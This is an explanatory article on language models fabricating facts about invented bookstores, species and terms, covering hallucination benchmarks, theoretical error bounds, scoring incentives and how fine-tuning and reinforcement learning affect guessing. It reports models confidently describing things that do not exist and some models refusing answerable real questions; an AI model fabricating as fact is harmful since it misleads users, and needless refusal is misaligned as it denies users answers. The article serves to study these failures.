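# Hallucination about invented people, places and works in instruction-tuned language models, and how far reinforcement learning reduces it

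## What happens when a model is asked about something that does not exist

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a vast amount of writing. Companies train these models further to answer questions as assistants. These assistants are known to hallucinate, which means they produce fluent statements with no basis, and this is clearest when a user asks about something that does not exist.

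*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, gives the example of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. The researchers had language models brainstorm names for businesses, events and products, then searched the web to make sure that nothing real had those names. When a user in the example asks about Storyhouse, the model replies "Alright!" and praises the shop's unique collections of novels, giving a reader who did not already know better no reason to doubt that it exists.

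How often a model treats an invented thing as real depends a good deal on how the user asks. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six fairly small assistant models with questions about more than 60,000 made-up terms and names. The models treated the invention as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether a term or name existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, which takes its existence for granted. The overall rate also varied by model, from 7.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

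### Which replies count as failures

An invented entity, such as Storyhouse, is a person, place, work, product or disease that someone made up for a test. The only true answer to a question about it is that it is unknown. A fabrication is a specific answer that a model gives as fact without any basis. Abstention means saying that one does not know, or that the thing seems not to exist, instead of answering. In practice, models also give other kinds of replies.

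| Reply | What it would look like for Storyhouse | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricates | Describes the stock, the address, the founder | Yes |
| Says it does not know | Has no information on a shop of that name | No |
| Doubts the premise | The shop does not seem to exist | No |
| Asks what is meant | Wants a district, or a Chinese name | No |
| Offers a near match openly | Suggests a real shop with a similar name | No, if the real shop exists |
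| Guesses from the name, and says so | Presumably a shop that sells fiction | No |
| Withholds the detail but grants the thing | The opening date is not on record | Partly |
| Swaps in something else silently | Describes a different shop without comment | Yes, though hard to score |

Jung and Gonen count as abstention every reply that withholds the requested information, even if it withholds only a date or a place and treats the thing itself as real. That seems generous, because the user still leaves believing in an event that never happened. Their scoring also doesn't cover replies that substitute something real for the invented thing without saying so. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", one of their made-up terms, a model might explain the death-inducing signaling complex, a real structure in cell biology, without mentioning the switch. Even if the explanation were accurate, the user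 would probably not notice that it answers a different question.

A reply that abstains in its first sentence can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false. For instance, a reply from Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B correctly expressed doubt that there was any well-known "Delta Air train crash", then described a fictitious incident involving a plane and a derailment near Atlanta.

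A model may hedge and still treat an invented entity as real. Bang and colleagues made up the plant name *Koponeniella brandegeei* from pieces of real names. One of Anthropic's Claude 3 models described it as a flowering plant native to Mexico, and added that it could say little more with confidence. The caution is welcome, but the description is still false. Bang and colleagues score such a reply as a false acceptance. The false acceptance rate is the share of questions about invented entities that a model answers as if the entity were real.

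### Well-known, obscure and invented

Testers can ask about three sorts of thing, and the same behaviour means something different for each.

A model has almost certainly learned well-known facts, such as the capital of France. Stating such a fact correctly from training, without a search, is factual recall. Abstaining here is a false refusal, which means not answering a question the model should be able to answer.

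Obscure entities are real but appear so rarely in training text that the model is unlikely to recall facts about them. These cases matter most in ordinary use, but test results on them are hard to interpret. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked a small Qwen model 153 obscure questions. When asked who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, the model confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. It abstained on none of the 153 questions and got about a third right, but the score doesn't show how many of those correct answers it recalled and how many it guessed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, describes a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and, with identical instructions, gave the right protein variant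 on some runs and a wrong one on others. A tester who ran the question once might have credited the model with knowing the answer.

This doubt doesn't arise with an invented entity. There is no fact to recall, so no specific answer can be right by luck, and Jung and Gonen can treat any information about the entity as hallucination by definition. Some general facts can still be inferred from a name, such as that a bookstore sells books, but a model that gives the store's founder or opening year has made that detail up.

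A drawback of testing with invented entities is that models might handle them better than obscure real ones. *HalluHard* (2026) compared made-up artworks and paper titles with works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more readily on the made-up items. The suggested reason is that an obscure item has left some trace in training, enough to prompt an answer but too little to get it right, while a made-up one has usually left nothing consistent. Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented and rare things rise and fall together across models and question types (a correlation of 0.78, against 0.31 for invented and common things). Invented entities are therefore a reasonable guide to which models fabricate more, but the fabrication rate measured on them probably understates the rate for obscure ones.

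### Hallucination, factuality and the quarrel over words

Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. Factuality is agreement with the world as established sources record it. The two differ more often than one might expect. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and in late 2024 a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers Tokyo, in 2021. This is wrong, because Paris had since hosted the Games, but it is consistent with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. Now suppose the user pastes in a document which states that Cape Town hosted the 2024 Games and asks what the document says. If the model answers Paris, it has named the real host, but the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

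Bang and colleagues call a conflict with the input intrinsic hallucination, and a conflict with the training data extrinsic hallucination. Storyhouse is an example of the extrinsic kind. Their definition is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Invented entities avoid this problem, because a description of a shop that does not exist and appears in no text is wrong whether it is checked against the training data or the real world.

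In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so. Kim and colleagues want to restrict the term to confident errors, where "confident" means only that the reply contains no explicit sign of doubt, whatever the model's inner state. Under their definition, a model that answers "I don't know" has not hallucinated, even if it scores zero on a quiz.

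Others would drop the word "hallucination" entirely. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no senses. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false details that a patient produces without recognising them as false and without meaning to deceive, though they grant that fewer people know the word. Kazei adopts it for much the same reason. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* cautions that models resemble patients in their observable behaviour, filling a gap with something coherent, but that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

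"Confabulation" has since acquired conflicting technical meanings. In the *Nature* paper, it means claims that are wrong and arbitrary, like the sotorasib answers that changed from run to run. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist through every rewording and sampling setting they try, and call an error that sometimes gives way to the right answer a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib answers therefore count as confabulation only under the first definition. "Fabrication" is less ambiguous, and Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred it.

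### Fiction is a different matter

A model that invents details for a short story set in a bookstore called Storyhouse has done nothing wrong, because the user asked for fiction. Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes between sincere and performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a genuine claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both sides know is not the speaker's own view, as in role-play, and it doesn't violate the constitution's honesty rules. The constitution also allows answers within a framework that is clear from context, so Claude can explain what a tarot card means without first debating whether tarot works. Fabrication, as discussed here, is always a sincere assertion, as when a user asks for facts about a shop that does not exist and the model describes it as if it were real.

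Famous fictional characters are also a separate case. Sherlock Holmes never lived, but many texts give his address, so a model can get it right or wrong. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates cities and drugs from published fiction from newly synthesised ones because many of the fictional ones have probably appeared in training text. Storyhouse is a useful test because nobody has written about it.

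### How developers turn a text predictor into an assistant

Developers first train a base model on a vast collection of text. They repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. The base model can then continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

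The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good answers, often written by people, to a collection of requests. This stage turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests as an assistant. The model learns the form of the answers as well as their content, including from examples that decline to answer.

Preference training then works from comparisons between answers. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) lays out the version that OpenAI's researchers established. After SFT, the model produces several answers to each request and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings and so can put a score on any new answer. The assistant then generates answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and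 training shifts the assistant towards answers that score higher. Left alone, this process can pull the model a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. The quantity to maximise is roughly

reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ (the KL divergence) and β sets how strongly it counts.

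Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal with less machinery. It needs pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse, and no separate reward model. For each answer, let *d* be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × (*d* of the better answer − *d* of the worse answer)),

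where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In words, the loss falls as the model raises the better answer relative to the worse one, measured from where both began.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the assistant attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a program tests whether the result is right. The test result becomes the reward, replacing the score from a model of human preferences. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Developers often run RLVR as the last training stage, but the order varies and some models skip stages.

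DPO is a form of preference training that researchers often class as reinforcement learning (RL), though strictly speaking it is not. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats DPO and GRPO side by side as the standard methods, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents DPO's family as a way to optimise the RLHF objective directly from preference pairs. In RL, the model produces its own answers during training and is updated according to their scores. Ordinary DPO fits probabilities to a fixed set of pairs, "avoiding explicit RL optimization", as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts it. Some variants draw new pairs from the model as it trains, which makes them closer to RL. If fabrication drops after a DPO stage, the drop is therefore evidence about preference training, not RL.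 Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training, separates the effects of each stage.

### Better judgement, or more declining?

We need to find out whether RL lowers the rate of fabrication. Where it does, we also need to find out whether the model has become better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot, or whether it now declines more questions of every kind.

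A low false acceptance rate does not show that a model can tell invented things from real ones, since a model that refused every request would score zero. Bang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of invented entities as real, while OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 42%. But Llama abstained almost as often on short questions about real Wikipedia facts (83%) as on invented entities (about 87%), whereas GPT-4o abstained on 4% of the real ones and 58% of the invented ones.

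Some of Llama's refusals were surely justified. The Wikipedia questions were detailed, and the model was wrong on nearly half of those it attempted, so its 83% refusal rate overstates how often it declined a question it could have answered. Still, it answered only 9% of the questions correctly, against 53% for GPT-4o. The Gemma 2 models are a starker example in one part of the same test. They gave no information about invented medicines, but they also declined to discuss real ones, so the result doesn't show that they could tell the two apart.

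## Theory: why guessing can be the trained response

A model that has learned nothing about Storyhouse could say so, but many models describe the shop anyway. This results from both how a base model learns from text and how developers later correct and score its answers.

### Good predictions can be bad statements

A base model learns to give high probability to text that resembles its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates how this can produce false statements, using a sentence that says Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that generates whole sentences of this kind without any facts to draw on will nearly always write false ones, because far more such sentences are false than true.

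One popular explanation is that training rewards right answers and never penalises wrong ones. *Worth Reading* (2026), a short blog post, credits it to the writer Scott Alexander, who prefers the term "shameless guesses" to "hallucinations". This explanation doesn't quite fit pretraining, the first stage of training. In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss is larger the less probability it gave to the piece that came next. It doesn't commit to a guess, as a commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, pointed out.

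Suppose a document gives the birthday of someone who appears nowhere else. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is −ln(1/365), or about 5.9. If it puts 99% on one wrong date and spreads the rest evenly over the others, its loss is about 10.5. Pretraining therefore penalises overconfidence, and the even spread is the best the model can do. The false statement arises when the model writes, because it has to produce one date, and a reader who sees "14 March" can't tell that the model gave that date a probability of 1 in 365.

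Admitting ignorance would avoid the error, but a base model does this only about as often as people do in similar text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt asking for the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami, who do not exist. They note that the model is unlikely to stop partway and say it has no idea, because its training text seldom contains such retractions.

### Writing is at least as hard as sorting

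Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general link between writing false statements and failing to recognise them. They imagine a sorting test. Half of the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. Any base model can act as the sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

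error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text.

The proof relies on the two halves of the test having equal weight. Twice the sorting error is therefore the share of errors that land above the threshold plus the share of real text that lands below it.

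- Every error above the threshold has more than 1/|E| of the model's probability. The model therefore writes these errors at least as often as their share of all errors.
- If some share of real text lands below the threshold, the model must also write below-threshold statements about that often, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is error.

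Adding the two parts gives the bound.

The bound is useful only if δ is small, which there is good reason to expect after pretraining. If the model wrote above-threshold statements too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce its loss. Training that minimises the loss should therefore remove most of the gap. OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 fit this. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

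Sorting correct statements from incorrect ones is easy when there is a pattern to learn, which is why large models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't use their name to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The theorem implies that it will also write wrong dates.

### A floor from facts that appear only once

Putting a number on this requires knowing how much of the world's text concerns facts missing from the training text. Nobody can measure that share directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a large sample concern people who appear only once in it, then about a fifth of the next statements from the same source will concern people who have not appeared at all. A model may have learned every once-seen birthday perfectly and still make errors at this rate,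 because the errors concern people it never saw.

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate for their original bound. With high probability, a model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, minus its miscalibration and some small corrections. That result covers only text that a model writes without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions, and allowed for training text that sometimes answers "I don't know". In their version, with at least 99% probability,

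error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that answer a question no other example answers, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

If 20 million of 100 million training examples about birthdays each contain the only answer given for that person, *s* is 20%. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The third term is about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, which is close to the 20% that Kalai and colleagues give as a rule of thumb. With only a million examples, the third term grows to nearly 12%, and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to under 8%. The theorem is therefore most informative for very large collections of similar facts.

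Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate stays at about *s*, so no proof could raise the lower bound much for calibrated models in general. Real models can make more errors for other reasons, such as mistakes in the training text.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of the posts about trivia, such as who ate what for lunch, might be unique, which would put the floor on fabrication near 50%. Few published papers count as once-seen, because most turn up in several places, such as indexes, CVs and university pages. The theorem therefore does not explain invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to store many things besides titles.

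The bound also depends on unseen facts being roughly equally likely, but real facts are often more predictable. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a person who eats the same lunch every day. A model that learns such habits could hallucinate less than the bound suggests.

### Why the floor does not bind an assistant

The theorem applies to a model that matches its training text, but developers can train an assistant to stop matching it. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. People do not write this way, so the system is badly calibrated as a model of text and the floor does not apply to it.

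OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, argues that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain, although some headlines have presented it as mathematically inevitable. The post adds that abstaining well can take less ability than answering well. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

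Invented entities fall outside the theorem for another reason. In the birthday version, every question has one correct answer besides "I don't know", and the test questions come from the same distribution as the training text. A question about Storyhouse meets neither condition. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as a separate source of error but give no bound for it. A base model plausibly treats an invented bookstore as it treats an unseen real one, because text that introduces a bookstore usually goes on to describe it. But this is an analogy, and it doesn't explain why a model still fabricates after developers have trained it as an assistant.

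### How scoring can favour a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing in the later stages of training to developers optimising models for tests that reward it. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If *p* is the chance that the model's best answer is right, answering scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores none, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero.

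Now subtract *k* points for a wrong answer. Answering earns

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

on average, while abstaining still earns 0. The first quantity is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, answering pays if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With *k* = 3, it has to be more than 75% likely.

| Question | Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, *k* = 1 | Average score, *k* = 3 |
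|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Half-remembered fact | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Stranger's birthday | 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| Founding year of an invented shop | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Kalai and colleagues apply the same rule in reverse, first choosing a confidence threshold *t* and then setting the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*). (For a threshold of 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) School examiners have long used milder penalties. A zoology lecturer who commented on Astral Codex Ten deducts 0.3 points for a wrong answer, which by this formula discourages only guesses that are less than about 23% likely to be right.

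Most AI benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which an abstention may score lower than a reply containing hallucinations.

As an example of how this distorts comparisons, OpenAI gives the following results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

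| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51, both lower than the 0 a program would score by abstaining on every question.

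### From benchmark scores to training rewards

A training reward changes a model's parameters, but a benchmark score can influence them only through developers, who want good published scores and choose training data, rewards and checkpoints accordingly. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The indirect influence is believable, but Kalai and colleagues argue for it from incentives and do not test it with an experiment.

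The SimpleQA figures suggest that developers can resist the pressure from benchmarks to train models that guess. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of the questions, although its accuracy was two points lower than an older model's. The two models differ in many other ways, so abstention alone could lower accuracy by more or less than two points. Still, a developer that wants fewer fabrications can penalise errors in training without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

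Even if every leaderboard began deducting points for errors, a model whose training reward scores a wrong answer and an abstention the same would keep guessing until its developers changed the reward.

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They argue that a hidden penalty forces a compromise, because a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another. If the question states the threshold, one model could in principle do well at every threshold, and testers could check whether it abstains more as the threshold rises.

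### When no specific answer can be right

The case for guessing is weaker for invented entities. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring, but they assume that every question has a response that earns the point and that abstaining never earns it. No founding year is correct for an invented entity such as Storyhouse, so a fabricated year and an abstention both score 0, and the scoring favors neither.

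The incentive to fabricate must therefore come from elsewhere, probably from questions about obscure things that are real. Suppose a model is asked when 100 equally unfamiliar shops were founded. Half of the shops are real, and it guesses the right year for five of them. Answering every question earns 5 points and abstaining on every question earns none, so training would favour answering all 100, although half of the answers describe shops that don't exist. Even if training included only the real shops, a model that learned to guess about unfamiliar ones would probably do the same when a user asked about an invented one.

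How far the habit of guessing carries over to invented names depends on whether the model can tell them from obscure real ones. *HalluHard* suggests that models partly can, since they abstained more readily on the made-up items. PhantomBench found a link between abstaining on rare things and abstaining on invented ones. This is what we would expect if the same habit of guessing affected both, but it doesn't show that right-or-wrong scoring produced the habit.

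This affects how many correct answers a model should lose when it fabricates less. An answer about an invented entity has no chance of being right, so if the model can recognise such entities, even a tiny penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice. It could then stop fabricating without losing any correct answers. If it can't tell the 100 shop names apart, a penalty of 1 per wrong answer lowers the score for answering everything from 5 to −90. The model should then abstain on all of them, which removes the 50 fabrications about invented shops but also the five correct answers about real ones.

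Alexander's phrase "shameless guesses" suits the birthday case better than this one, since a guess normally has some chance of being right.

### Imitation can teach a model to answer without knowledge

SFT is another possible cause of hallucination, besides right-or-wrong scoring. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023 that SFT can teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, Schulman described a base model as holding a web of facts from its training text. On this view, fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how to use those facts and adds few new ones.

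Suppose one fine-tuning example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi". The model has already learned this, so the example teaches it to report what it has learned. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the correct answer, *Solo*. If the film is missing from the model's earlier training text, this example instead teaches the model to give a name without any basis for it. The same example would be harmless for a model that had learned about the film.

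An example answer that says "I don't know" to a question also teaches the model to withhold facts if the model has already learned the answer. The people who write the examples usually can't tell whether it has.

Goldberg's note *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) develops the argument, crediting Schulman's talk. He limits it to questions that a model has to answer from stored knowledge. It doesn't cover summarising a supplied text, because the text contains everything the model needs. He also warns against training small public models to copy ChatGPT's answers, a popular shortcut at the time. ChatGPT and the small model have learned different facts, so copying would train the small model to answer questions it has no knowledge of, and might also train it to abstain on questions it could have answered.

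Readers of Goldberg's note reasonably objected that fine-tuning often changes all of a model's parameters, so the model may simply learn that the film is called *Solo*. Goldberg accepts this possibility and considers it harmless but not very useful. Developers want the model to learn a way of answering that extends to new questions, and in this case it would learn to supply a plausible name. Fine-tuning experiments are needed to determine whether models mostly learn the fact or the practice.

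Another reader pointed to a chart in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant. It showed less hallucination after SFT than in the base model or after RLHF. A third reader replied that the chart pooled models of different sizes, and that only the largest model hallucinated less after SFT than after RLHF. Even so, the exchange undercuts Goldberg's remark that the argument "provably holds". He shows how imitation could encourage fabrication, but a model can also learn from good examples to be more careful, so the net effect could be more fabrication or less.

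### What reinforcement learning can add

RL scores a model on its own answers, so the score depends on what the model has learned. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and abstaining scores 0. The model attempts each question ten times. On a fact it has learned well, it gets nine answers right and averages 0.8, so answering is better than abstaining. On a fact it has not learned, it gets one answer right by luck and averages −0.8, so abstaining is better. Training then encourages the model to answer the first question and abstain on the second, and developers don't have to work out beforehand which facts it has learned.

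Without the penalty, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. Both are higher than the score for abstaining, so RL would teach the model to guess. Goldberg expects RL to discourage made-up answers in the long run because they are usually wrong, but that follows only if a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. He suggests such a reward, which is very high for a right answer, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for a wrong answer. He adds that it is hard to get right and that a model might learn to abstain too often.

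RL can also reinforce abstention only if the model already abstains some of the time. If none of its ten attempts is an abstention, no score can make abstention more likely relative to other responses. Schulman and Goldberg both propose starting with SFT on some examples that express uncertainty. The model would learn the wording from SFT and when to use it from RL.

Goldberg goes further, arguing that developers must use RL for this purpose because they can't know what a model has learned. That seems too strong if RL means only learning from scores on the model's own answers, because developers could instead quiz the model, write abstentions for the questions it fails, and train on them with ordinary SFT. But Goldberg uses the term broadly, for any method that relies on an outside score of the model's answers, and the quiz comes close to that. His argument does support the claim that training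 has to draw on information about the particular model.

Typical RLHF provides this information poorly. According to The Decoder, Schulman noted that a reward model trained on rankings does not measure well how much better one answer is than another. A slightly wrong answer and a wholly invented one can both lose to the same correct answer, and the rankings then give little indication that the invented one is worse. Human raters may also lack the information to check a claim, and so approve whatever sounds convincing. Someone who has never heard of Storyhouse might well prefer a warm description of its novels to a statement that no such shop seems to exist, and RL would then reward the fabrication.

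Long answers are even harder to score because most mix correct and incorrect statements. Schulman's extreme example was a single mistake in 100 lines of code. A description of an invented shop could contain several true sentences about Hong Kong, and one overall score would not indicate which sentences the model should drop.

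## Test questions about real and invented things

Testing how well a model can tell invented things from real ones requires questions about both. The questions about real things measure how much the model recalls and how often it declines to answer, while those about invented things measure how often it fabricates.

### Short questions with one answer

Because long replies are hard to score, testers usually measure factual recall with short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. Human annotators wrote the questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each had to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers differed.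 A third annotator tried 1,000 of the remaining questions, and from the disagreements the researchers estimated that about 3% were still faulty, for instance because they had two right answers.

The annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. The test is therefore deliberately hard, and a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of everyday questions wrong.

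Another language model grades each reply against the reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It marks a reply incorrect if it contains a wrong answer, even a hedged one. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A reply that correctly names Wout Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades.

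Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of the original SimpleQA questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates and questions on which sources conflicted. They also accepted a range of values for numerical answers, which alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. A two-point gap between models can therefore come from the answer key. The cleaned set is no more typical of everyday use than the original, because Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had all got wrong.

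PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues published in 2023, rates each question by how popular its subject is, so testers can use it to see how recall falls as subjects become more obscure. Bang and colleagues point out that its scoring doesn't account for abstention, and suggest counting refusals as well.

Their own test of recall, PreciseWikiQA, is part of *HalluLens* and does count them. They sort Wikipedia pages into ten levels by how central each page is in the network of links, which roughly indicates how often its subject appears in training text. They then draw 500 pages from each level. Llama 3.1 70B writes a question about one section of each page, then answers it from the same text in a separate step. Human annotators checked 250 of these answers and found that 97.2% were right.

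Bang and colleagues assume models have trained on Wikipedia, so they count every refusal in PreciseWikiQA as a false refusal. This seems too strict, because a model can train on a page without retaining what is in it.

### How testers invent things

NonExistentRefusal, the *HalluLens* test of invented things, gets its names in two ways. One is to mix real names: Bang and colleagues swap words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria or medicines to make new ones, such as the species name *Penapis lusitanica*. They make 2,000 names of each kind and check them against the database that supplied the words.

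Language models brainstorm the generated names, such as Storyhouse. Bang and colleagues found that how difficult a name is depends on which model proposed it. Mistral Nemo, for example, accepted the fewest names when it had generated them itself. They therefore use three models from different companies, two to propose names and the third to combine them. They do this three times, producing a set of 650 names each time.

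They then put each name into one of ten wordings, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" Llama 3.1 70B judges whether the reply treats the thing as real, and its verdicts matched human ones on 94.77% of 440 replies. One example in its instructions is a reply that reports no record of the species *Pseudopagurodes crinita* and then describes the genus. The judge doesn't check the rest of the reply for accuracy, so this one passes even if the description of the genus is wrong.

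*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes UnknownBench, which puts names from an online fantasy-name generator into the same question templates as real names. For example, models are asked for the capital of Eprurg, an invented country, and the capital of France. The benchmark has 2,078 questions about invented animals, foods, countries, medicines, sports and general concepts, and 2,072 about real ones. Because the wording is matched, a model that declines more of the questions about invented things must be responding to the names.

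Claude 2 made up ingredients for Iron Soy Jelly, including iron powder and soybean powder. ChatGPT said the Arachuito, an invented animal, was the Brazilian wandering spider under another name, and gave its lifespan.

Liu and colleagues detect refusals by searching for words of apology, denial or abstention. Their main results pool questions about invented names with questions that contain false premises or altered nouns, all of which are unanswerable. In these pooled results, GPT-4 refused 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones. The base version of Llama 2 13B refused about 7% of both, while the chat version refused 31% of the unanswerable questions and 13% of the answerable ones. Assistant training evidently made the model better at telling the two apart, though the chat version also refused more answerable questions. The comparison can't separate the effects of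 supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, because the chat version had been through both.

### Four measures and two models

Besides the false acceptance rate, these tests mostly report three measures, all of them for real questions.

- Accuracy is the share of all real questions that a model answers correctly.
- The error rate among answered questions leaves out the real questions it declined.
- The false refusal rate is the share of real questions that it declined but would have got right.

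Suppose we give two models 500 questions about real things and 500 about invented ones. Model A answers every question and gets 300 of the real ones right. Model B answers 300 of the real questions and gets 240 right. It declines the other 200, 60 of which it would have got right. It also declines 450 of the invented questions.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 300/500 = 60% | 240/500 = 48% |
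| Error rate among answered questions | 200/500 = 40% | 60/300 = 20% |
| False acceptance rate | 500/500 = 100% | 50/500 = 10% |
| False refusal rate | 0/500 = 0% | 60/500 = 12% |
| All refusals on real questions | 0/500 = 0% | 200/500 = 40% |

Model A does better on accuracy and false refusals, and Model B does better on the two measures of error. The two models have learned the same amount, since B would also have got 300 right if it had answered every question. By declining 200 real questions, B avoided 140 wrong answers and lost 60 correct ones. *HalluLens* would report its false refusal rate as 40%, but the true figure is 12%. A tester could find the true figure only by making the model answer the questions it had declined.

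SimpleQA combines accuracy and the share of answered questions that are right into one number, the F-score. With *c* correct answers, *A* answered questions and *N* questions in all, it comes to

F = 2*c*/(*N* + *A*).

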